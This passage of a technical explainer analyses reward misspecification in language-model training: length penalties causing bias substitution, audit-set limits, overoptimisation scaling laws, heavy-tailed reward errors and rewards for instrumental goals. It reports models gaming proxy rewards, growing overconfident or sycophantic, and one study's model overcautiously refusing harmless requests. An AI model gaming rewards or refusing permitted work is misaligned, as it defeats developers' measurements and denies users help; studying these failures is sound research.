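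The pandemic case is closer to the problem of candour, because the proxy counts health and economic costs but leaves out political cost entirely. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This was good policy on both measured costs, but it meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which the researchers count as politically costly.

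In the running example, we can separate the loss from leaving a property out from the loss due to wrong weights. If the developer could score candour and gave it the same weight as the other two scores, V would rise by 1.90 per unit of pressure and candour by 0.58. Without a score for candour, the best weights on the two remaining scores raise V by 1.76 and candour by 0.35. Equal weights reduce these gains to 1.61 and 0.06. The omission and the wrong weights therefore reduce the gain in V by about the same amount, and the wrong weights reduce the gain in candour slightly more than the omission does.

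### Harmless in the table, harmful in training

A "no" in the table does not establish that a misweighting is harmless, because harm that doesn't appear with larger networks may appear with longer training. In Riverraid, the true reward is for surviving as long as possible while flying smoothly, and the proxy gives too little weight to smoothness. Larger networks did not lower the true reward. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on the same kind of proxy for more steps, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then fell as the proxy kept rising.

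The traffic results have a similar complication. For a separate test of methods for detecting bad policies, one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, leaving out ambiguous cases. The test included two misweighted traffic rewards, and the researcher labelled 7 of 10 policies problematic for one and 9 of 12 for the other. The main table, however, records a drop in true reward as networks grow for only one misweighted traffic reward. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since a reward can produce some poor policies without that drop. But they make it hard to read the table as evidence that three quarters of misweightings are safe.

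Pan and colleagues also tested whether a high correlation between proxy and true reward is evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise. They estimated the correlation from 30 runs each of a policy from very early in training and the policy with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even where training on the proxy had lowered the true reward. It was lower for the trained policy than for the early one.

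An efficiency of 92% applies to selecting among the answers the developer sampled, so a model may not keep 92% of the gain after long training.

### Weights in language-model training

Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on how much weights matter. CAREAgent's results differed only modestly across three quite different sets of weights. In Rombach and colleagues' experiments on business-process diagrams, however, changes in the reward had effects as large as using reinforcement learning at all.

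Selection theory alone doesn't explain the worst of those results. If the scores for syntax, readability and fidelity varied equally and independently, a total with one weight tripled would correlate at 0.87 with the equal-weight total. Best-of-n on the new total would raise the emphasised score faster than before. But when the researchers tripled the weight on syntax, Llama's syntax score collapsed. The cause must be either how the scores vary within a group of answers or the training itself, and the breeders' estimates don't cover either.

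Rombach and colleagues also measured the variability of the models' output, which no component of the reward scored. They trained two model families under 48 configurations, which combined six rewards with different starting models and methods of generating text. Reinforcement learning reduced variability more than sixfold. A company that wants predictable diagrams may welcome this, but in some configurations the model converged on a single template for its diagrams.

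The researchers gave invalid diagrams a reward of either −1 or 0. For Qwen, using −1 rather than 0 also reduced the risk of converging on a template, so it helped preserve variety, which the reward did not target. Changing the penalty had no measurable effect for Llama.

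## What happens when a known bias is penalised?

Penalising a known bias usually reduces it, but also shifts other properties correlated with it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became somewhat more confident and much less accurate on factual questions.

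Length is the most familiar bias. Raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, so reward models learn to score long answers higher, and optimising those scores makes answers longer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on removing them. The usual fix for length is to subtract a penalty for every token (a word or part of a word). The penalty is one more component with a negative weight, so the drift law applies to it.

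### What the drift law predicts

If properties are normally distributed, KL-penalised training shifts the average of a property U by Cov(U, I)/β. Suppose the developer subtracts g × L from the composite reward, where L is length. Then

change in the drift of U = −g × Cov(L, U) / β

The penalty changes length itself by −g × Var(L)/β, which is the effect she wants. For any other property, the sign of the change depends on that property's covariance with length. If shorter answers tend to sound more confident, the covariance is negative and the penalty makes answers sound more confident.

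In the running example, suppose the developer uses equal weights with β at 1 and notices that training makes answers longer. Length, L, has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with approval and 0 with accuracy. Its covariance with candour is also 0.3, because admitting doubt makes answers longer. Optimising A + F therefore raises average length by 0.3 standard deviations, and subtracting 0.3 × L from the reward cancels the increase exactly. The penalty also cuts the gain in candour from 0.10 to 0.01, and the gain in V from 2.50 to 2.32.

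With length as a third component, the Smith-Hazel formula gives best weights of 0.32 for approval, 1.64 for accuracy and +0.50 for length. The developer doesn't value length itself, but its weight is positive because it helps to predict candour, which she values but can't score. The penalty therefore moves the weight on length in the wrong direction. A penalty could easily be right if long answers were mostly padding, so showing that the reward favours length isn't enough to decide whether to penalise it.

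Lamparth and colleagues call this side effect *reward bias substitution* and describe it as optimisation pressure moving from one bias to another. The formula suggests a slightly different explanation, in which the original reward held confidence down by lengthening answers and the penalty removes that restraint. The reward's own weight on confidence doesn't appear in the formula, so confidence would rise even if the reward ignored it. Best-of-n and GRPO come closer to redirecting pressure, because under them the remaining components count for more if the penalty reduces the spread of the total reward.

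### Five possible outcomes

To classify what a repair does, Lamparth and colleagues first define how much a reward depends on each feature of an answer. They take a fixed collection of answers, the *audit set*, and find the weighted sum of features that best approximates the reward on it. The coefficients are the reward's *linear reliance* on the features. If φ is the list of an answer's features, then

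g = (mean of φφᵀ)⁻¹ × (mean of φ × reward)

This regression is the same kind that gave the Smith-Hazel weights, except that it predicts the reward instead of the true objective. The standard correction subtracts g₁φ₁ from the reward, where φ₁ is the unwanted feature and g₁ is its coefficient in the regression. On the audit set, the corrected reward's reliance on φ₁ is exactly zero, and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. A developer who checks the correction on the same answers she used to calculate it will therefore always find that it worked.

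However, length can still drift even when the corrected reward has no reliance on it. Suppose this reward still has a weight of 1 on confidence, and confidence has a covariance of −0.5 with length. With β at 1, training on the corrected reward shortens answers by half a standard deviation.

A feature of an answer is *spurious* if the average true objective doesn't depend on it once the answer's other features are known. Lamparth and colleagues compare a model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original reward, at the same β. The outcome depends on whether the true objective rises and whether any spurious feature changes, other than the one the correction targets.

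| True objective | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A penalty can overcorrect because it is too large, in which case a smaller one would help. It can also overcorrect because the penalised feature carried real information about quality, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer.

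The definition of substitution covers any change in a second spurious feature, even a welcome one. If a length penalty also made answers less flattering and left the true objective unchanged, the result would count as neutral substitution in the table.

### Why a fixed audit set can't separate them

According to the paper's main theorem, there are four situations that no test can tell apart using only an audit set, even if the test uses the original reward, the corrected reward, every feature and the true objective for each answer in the set. The correction leads to success in one situation, contaminated success in another, harmful substitution in a third and overcorrection in the fourth.

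The proof uses normal distributions and three features, called here length, confidence and accuracy. The true objective is accuracy alone. The reward is the sum of all three features, and the correction removes length. In the audit set, the features are uncorrelated. The four situations differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in the reference policy's answers. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated in all four. With β = 1, the drift law gives the results below.

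| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true objective | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The table uses a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, where the original proof uses +0.5. With +0.5, the correction lowers confidence as well as length, which still counts as substitution but is hardly a new bias. The proof works with either sign.

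The audit results are identical because the audit set and both rewards are identical. The audit answers didn't come from the model the developer is about to train, so they carry no information about how length varies with accuracy in that model's answers. Adding more features or audit questions doesn't help. *RewardBench* and *RM-Bench* both use fixed collections of answers, so the theorem covers them.

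It doesn't cover a developer who audits answers from her own reference policy. As Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, she can estimate every change in the table before training by reweighting those answers by e^(I/β), once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. This is the forecast already derived from the drift law. It becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely produces, because a sample will contain few or none of them.

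Despite the theorem, a fixed test can still help a developer choose a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of labelling error and optimised a model against each. Accuracy on *RewardBench* had a rank correlation with the quality of the results, as scored by other reward models, of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. However, reward models with similar accuracy led to substantially different results.

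The choice of audit answers can reverse a correction when the reward isn't linear in length. In one of the paper's examples, the reward contains length and its square, so it rises with length among average or long answers but falls among very short ones. If the audit answers have the same average length as the reference policy's answers, the reliance on length is 1, so the correction penalises length and causes harmful substitution. If the audit answers are 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the reliance is −1.4, so the correction rewards length and the true objective rises.

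### What the trained models' outputs can reveal

A second theorem states that a developer can identify the outcome if she also examines the outputs of the models trained on the original and corrected rewards. The outcomes are defined by averages over those outputs, so she can calculate how far each spurious feature and the true objective have moved, then find the matching cell in the table of outcomes.

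The theorem requires rewards and features to be bounded. It also assumes that no feature duplicates a combination of others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay the same. Real features satisfy the last condition only roughly, since a very short answer, for example, can't contain many exclamation marks.

The practical requirements are harder to meet. The developer needs the value of the true objective for each output, but if she could easily get it she would have little need for a proxy. In practice she has to use a substitute, such as accuracy on questions with known answers. She also needs a list of the spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a good result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel".

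The classification uses only averages. If a penalty made a model more confident on medical questions and less confident on questions about films, its average confidence might not change, and the developer could record the penalty as a success.

### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general user requests. They used GRPO with a KL penalty and an existing reward model from the Skywork family. They subtracted λ points from each answer's score for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four models at each setting, each for 600 steps.

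They then tested the models on different material. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the model had to give both an answer and the probability that it was right. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. To measure sycophancy, they asked questions, challenged the model's replies and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
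| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without a penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the shifts that appeared once it was added. At λ = 8, confidence rose and TriviaQA accuracy fell, both by statistically significant amounts, while MMLU accuracy and sycophancy showed no reliable change. Confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated probability than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% would make confidence uninformative.

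The paper classifies this as harmful substitution, with confidence as the second spurious feature and TriviaQA accuracy as the true objective. If the true objective were MMLU accuracy instead, the same models would show neutral substitution.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. A shift towards confident wording doesn't obviously explain why a model would answer fewer trivia questions correctly. More refusals would also lower accuracy, and the researchers didn't count them, though they think an increase is unlikely. The size of the fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

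The largest penalty, λ = 8, was also severe. Under it, an answer 50 tokens longer than another needs a score four points higher to receive the same total reward. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would prefer an answer with that lead 98% of the time. Unpenalised training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. The smaller penalty, λ = 4, more than reversed this, bringing the average to 188, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that four models per setting were too few to detect a real effect there. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length.

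The experiment also doesn't test the drift formula directly. The researchers didn't measure how length and confidence varied together in the training answers, or check whether high-scoring answers became more confident as training proceeded. They measured confidence on a different kind of prompt.

### Evidence for the mechanism

Two other studies make the proposed mechanism plausible. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that language models often write longer answers when they are uncertain, adding qualifications and elaboration. Leng and colleagues (2025) appended different confidence ratings to identical answers and found that reward models gave higher scores when the stated confidence was higher. A length penalty therefore discourages hedging, and the reward model does little to restore it.

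Miao and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of penalty on three other models, using another form of reinforcement learning. Performance still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that the model was too cautious and refused harmless requests. They showed this with examples but didn't compare refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty. If the pattern is real, a length penalty can make one model overconfident and another overcautious.

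Side effects can also be benign. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a write-up by Luc Feron and a co-author, describes training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, which both write out their reasoning before answering, on mathematics problems using GRPO with a length penalty. The researchers expected the penalty to make the models omit relevant information, but the reasoning became more faithful on a test in which each question came with a hint. They also found some laziness and shortcuts, none of which seriously worried them. The drift law allows for either result, since a length penalty increases any property that is more common in short answers.

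It is hard to predict even whether a length penalty would increase or reduce sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to posts in which Reddit users asked whether they were at fault in a dispute. Other users had judged each of these posters to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and between posts. That suggests a length penalty would increase sycophancy on such questions. But when the researchers measured sycophancy by the models' separate one-word verdicts, they found no reliable link with length.

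The dataset also has only one open-ended reply per model to each post, so the analysis compares replies from different models, but drift depends on how length and endorsement vary among the replies one model might give. The training experiment didn't settle the question either, because it measured sycophancy by challenging the model's factual answers, and the model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers before training.

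### Two published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published methods for removing length bias from a trained reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit a smooth curve of score against length and subtract it from the scores. Fein and colleagues instead find a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, and remove it. Lamparth and colleagues call this a linear probe.

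They applied both methods to five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the curve did very well on the usual measure, which is the correlation between score and length over all answers pooled. The average absolute correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

Best-of-n selects among answers to the same prompt, and within each prompt the average size of the correlation instead rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the within-prompt correlations and how often a judge preferred the answers chosen after each correction to those chosen without it. The judge's verdicts are adjusted for length.

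| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | With curve | With probe | Preferred, curve | Preferred, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

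With the curve, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, but on GSM8K, the set of arithmetic problems, all five favoured longer ones. This is probably because a curve fitted across prompts also picks up differences between prompts. If requests that call for long answers tend to score well, the curve overstates the benefit of length and the correction penalises length too much. If hard arithmetic problems produce long answers with low scores, the correction can reward length instead.

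The effects on quality were mostly small. With the curve, results on AlpacaEval improved for two reward models, worsened for two and hardly changed for one. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where accuracy with the Allen model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The probe did better overall, but it too made the Allen model's choices worse on AlpacaEval. That model already slightly favoured short answers, so it had no bias towards length to remove.

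Two of the probe's developers, Fein and Lamparth, are also the re-test's first two authors. They ran the rival method at a standard setting without tuning it for each reward model, although Huang and colleagues had found a stronger setting that did better on *RewardBench*. The comparison between the methods is therefore less secure than the finding that the pooled correlation can vanish while the within-prompt correlation grows. The re-test also doesn't show substitution, because the researchers didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other feature of the chosen answers.

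### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that a mitigation succeeded by the paper's definition. In five, the true objective fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for the two re-tested methods comes from the re-test. Another twelve reported an improvement in the optimised model's outputs, but not changes across a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the true objective on the optimised model's outputs.

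Many of these corrections may have worked well, but the results leave open whether something else also changed. Most of the works appeared before anyone had proposed this standard.

Bu and colleagues (2025) examined two ways of making reward models less dependent on answer length. Both reduced the correlation between score and length but also made the models worse at predicting raters' choices. When raters preferred the longer answer, the error rate more than doubled.

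Park and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The trained model's implicit score for an answer correlated only weakly with length on the training data, but substantially on the model's own answers. A length penalty shortened answers, but in 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty, length still accounted for 19% to 37% of the variation in the model's implicit scores for its own answers.

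None of the 30 works measured confidence in the optimised model's answers, although a length penalty is likely to change it.

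## When does further optimisation turn gain into loss?

Under the drift law, the true objective V falls whenever its covariance with the composite reward is negative among the answers the model currently writes. That covariance can start positive and become negative during training, so a developer can't extrapolate from early measurements of drift.

### Why early drift misleads

Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer. Careless answers have a composite reward of 0 and aren't candid. Careful, candid answers have a reward of 2. Careful, flattering answers have a reward of 3 and aren't candid. The table shows how the mix changes under KL-penalised training as the strength of the reward, 1/β, increases.

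| Strength of reward | Careless | Candid | Flattering | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 16% | 74% | 11% | 1.79 |
| 2 | 2% | 71% | 27% | 2.23 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 49% | 51% | 2.51 |
| 4 | 0% | 26% | 74% | 2.74 |

At first, rewards differ mainly between careless and careful answers. Nearly all the careful answers are candid, so candour rises with the reward. At a strength of 2, the careless answers have almost gone, and the remaining differences in reward are between candid and flattering answers. The flattering ones earn more, so further optimisation reduces candour. At a strength of 4, candid answers are rarer than they were before training, although the average reward has risen throughout. The developer could hardly have foreseen this from 100 reference answers, because only about two of them would have been flattering.

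Best-of-n and ideal KL-penalised training leave the average V among equally scored answers unchanged, so they affect overall V only by shifting the mix towards higher scores. Let g(t) be the average V among answers with a composite reward of t. If g rises all the way to the highest reward, V never falls, however strong the optimisation, but if g is lower at the highest reward than just below it, enough optimisation will lower V. In the table, the share of candid answers is 0, 1 and 0 at rewards of 0, 2 and 3, so candour rises and then falls as optimisation increases.

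When the composite reward and V are jointly normal, g is a straight line, so the simple drift formula has no turning point. This follows from the normality assumption, not from evidence about language models. V also can't fall if the composite reward equals m, the average V of answers with the same component scores, because then g(t) = t.

Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways true reward can change as optimisation increases under best-of-n and similar methods: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall (overoptimisation), decline immediately, or decline and then improve. The fact that a proxy is imperfect doesn't by itself determine which of these occurs.

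### When valued properties compete

Trade-offs often appear late in optimisation because most ordinary answers are worse than they need to be. A careless answer can become clearer, more accurate and more candid at once. Once an answer of a given length has nothing left to cut, another sentence of praise has to replace something useful, perhaps a warning.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that maximises a proxy containing only some of the attributes a person values. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes in the proxy.

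Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its true utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can sum to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

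Suppose the platform's two scored attributes start at 1, its two unscored attributes start at 7, and every floor is 0. Total utility is then 16. If the scored attributes rise together and the unscored ones fall together, the total reaches 20, the highest possible, when all four equal 5. It then declines, returning to 16 when the scored attributes are at 7 and the unscored ones at 1, and ends at 14.1.

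At the start, a small increase in a scored attribute lowers an unscored one by only a seventh as much, so each point of proxy adds 0.86 to total utility. Extrapolating that rate to the end of the process would give a total of 26.4, which isn't feasible. When all the attributes equal 5, a small increase in a scored attribute lowers an unscored one by the same amount. At the end of the process, gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy reduces utility by 1.9 points.

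The next table shows the final state for different proxies.

| Weights in the proxy | Final values | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 3 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 8.7, 2.9, 2.9, 2.9 | 17.3 |
| 1 : 1 : 0 : 0 | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 : 1 : 0 : 0 | 9.5, 3.2, 0, 0 | 12.6 |

Tripling one weight leaves the platform 2.7 points below the result with the best proxy, but still better off than at the start. Omitting two attributes leaves it 5.9 points below that result and worse off than at the start, and doing both leaves it 7.4 points below. An omission is a weight of zero, and a large enough error in the other weights can do similar damage. If the proxy includes all four attributes but gives one more than about 4 times the weight of the others, the platform ends below its starting point. Above about 6.5 times, it does worse than with the two omissions.

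Whether optimisation produces a gain or a loss also depends on the starting point. If all four attributes start at 2, total utility is 8 and most of the resources are unused. Optimising the proxy that omits two attributes again brings total utility to 14.1, which is a large improvement from this starting point.

### How bad can an omission be?

With floors of 0, the platform's loss is limited. Theorem 2 of the same paper gives the condition for losses without limit. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is *compact* (closed and bounded). Then optimising any continuous, increasing proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility to or below any given level, however low, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so if the set isn't compact for some u, this guarantee fails.

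Loosely, compactness means that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either infeasible or gives it a utility below u. Compactness fails if attributes always trade off one for one. Optimising a proxy that omits some of them would then shift resources between attributes without changing the total.

A second invented example shows why the floor matters. A scored attribute x uses x² units of resources, an unscored attribute y uses y units, and 100 units are available. True utility is x + y, which starts at 100 with x = 1 and y = 99. If y can't fall below 0, optimising x alone reduces utility to 10. With a floor of −100, utility falls to −86, and with a floor of −1,000, it falls to −967. If the proxy includes both attributes but gives x three times the weight of y, utility ends at 99.25, one point below the best possible, and lowering the floor doesn't change that result.

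In the running example of approval, accuracy and candour, the omission and the wrong weights reduced the gain in V by similar amounts under moderate selection among existing answers. When optimisation runs to completion and an omitted property can become very bad, the omission can lower V far more than a moderate error in the weights would.

Theorem 3 gives conditions under which optimising the proxy helps at first. An attribute's *sensitivity* is how much utility rises when slightly more of the limited resource goes to it. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as the person does, then any increase in the proxy also increases true utility, close enough to the starting state. In the platform's case, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2 × its value), which is initially 0.5 for the first two attributes and 0.07 for the others. Scoring only the first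 two therefore raises utility until all four values are equal, after which further optimisation lowers it. Had the designers scored only diversity and well-being, utility would have fallen from the beginning.

The guarantee applies only to an efficient robot, which never sacrifices more of an omitted attribute than it needs to. Without that condition, a robot could wreck community well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only sure way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately. The paper's suggested remedies, which involve updating the proxy and limiting the robot's impact, also rely on the local guarantee.

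The model assumes optimisation raises the proxy as high as possible. KL-penalised training usually stops well before that, and nobody has measured the resource constraint on a language model's answers. The theorems establish that early improvement doesn't rule out a later collapse, but a developer can't use them to decide when to stop.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when to stop optimising in one artificial setting. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies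 and recorded the gold model's scores.

The gold score typically rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy model and differ between the two methods. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if the score peaked when choosing the best of 19 answers, the gain would be gone when choosing the best of about 8,100. Under the second formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence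 than a fit to existing data.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely improved on chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Adding a KL penalty only stopped training earlier. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without it, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also reached a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a developer can't apply a safe divergence from one method to the other. Wahi adds that even a small change is dangerous if it concentrates probability on an exploit the model already sometimes uses.

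Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the noise has the same variance as the gold score, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold score, however strongly the proxy is optimised. Gao and colleagues point out that the gold score would then keep rising. The errors in their reward models must have had a different distribution or depended on the quality of the answers.

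*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, reports similar curves for methods that train on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

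### How much optimisation can the data support?

The peak should come later if raters have compared more answers, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

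where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the developer knows nothing about the rest. Increasing K beyond roughly log(pM) brings no further benefit. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

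To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M and 57% for one proportional to M. The square-root curve fit better than the log M curve by a statistically clear margin only for the larger proxies.

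Postponing the peak therefore takes a lot more data. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Extra comparisons also can't make the approval score account for candour if raters don't reward it.

The theory better explains why the true reward levels off than why it falls. In its best case, the proxy equals the expected true reward given the data, so a larger divergence budget can't lower the average true reward. Aouad and colleagues approximated ideal KL-penalised training by reweighting sampled answers. They didn't test training by gradient updates or human preferences.

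### Rare and enormous errors

Very large errors can make a composite reward useless under strong optimisation, even if they are extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are an example. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility V plus an error, and show that the outcome depends heavily on whether the error is heavy-tailed.

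Suppose V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the average V at different levels of the composite reward for two kinds of independent error with the same variance. One is heavy-tailed and follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Composite reward | Average V, normal error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
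| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

If the error is normally distributed, an answer that scores extremely well probably has both a high V and an error in its favour. If the error is heavy-tailed, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from a huge error on an ordinary answer. In that case, as optimisation pressure increases, V rises and then falls back to its average before training, so the developer loses the gain but ends up no worse off.

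A KL penalty doesn't prevent a model from raising its reward while V hardly changes. Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A model could give answers with rewards above 1,000 one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. If the reward had a normal distribution with the same variance, that increase would require a divergence of 1.5. Rarer and more extreme answers can give the same increase with a divergence as close to zero as we like. V hardly changes because 99.9% or more of the answers are the same as before.

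In a weighted sum, one component with heavy-tailed error is enough to make further optimisation turn gain into loss. Reducing that component's weight delays the loss but doesn't prevent it, because a tenth of a heavy-tailed error is still heavy-tailed. An unbounded approval score might have such an error, but a pass-or-fail fact-check can't because its score is bounded.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the result reverses and weakening the KL penalty raises V indefinitely. Independence is essential. In a counterexample from the paper, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad answers but has a random, zero-mean error for middling ones. Under extreme selection, V still falls back to its average, because an extreme score is more likely to come from a middling answer with a large positive error than from an exceptional answer.

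The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring texts found only modest rewards, and the Llama model would almost never produce the texts it found. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the experiments measured the scores rather than the errors in them.

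It also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors weren't independent of quality, so answers with large errors had features people dislike. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Adding a component to the reward can also cause a severe failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case where the added component rewards an *instrumental goal*, something people want only because it leads to something else.

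Their example has three states. A system spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an instrumental state with a reward of −1, then a final goal with a large reward, say 20, before returning to the common state. If each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average, so the best policy earns 19/102, or about 0.19 per step.

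If the designer's reward for the instrumental state is +1 instead of −1, a system that completes the cycle earns 0.21 per step on this proxy, but one that stays in the instrumental state forever earns 1. Optimising the proxy therefore produces a system that stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The change happens abruptly when the proxy reward for the instrumental state passes about 0.2, which is 1% of the reward for the final goal. Below that, the best policy on the proxy is still the right one.

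This is a serious exception to the finding that moderate errors in weights do little harm. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that lead to it: the system can't reach the highly rewarded states often, and it can remain in a state that is useful as a step but unrewarding in itself. An agent doing long research tasks might meet both conditions if it earned a small bonus for every source it read and a large one for a finished report. The result doesn't apply to choosing among finished answers, because the system then has no state to remain in.

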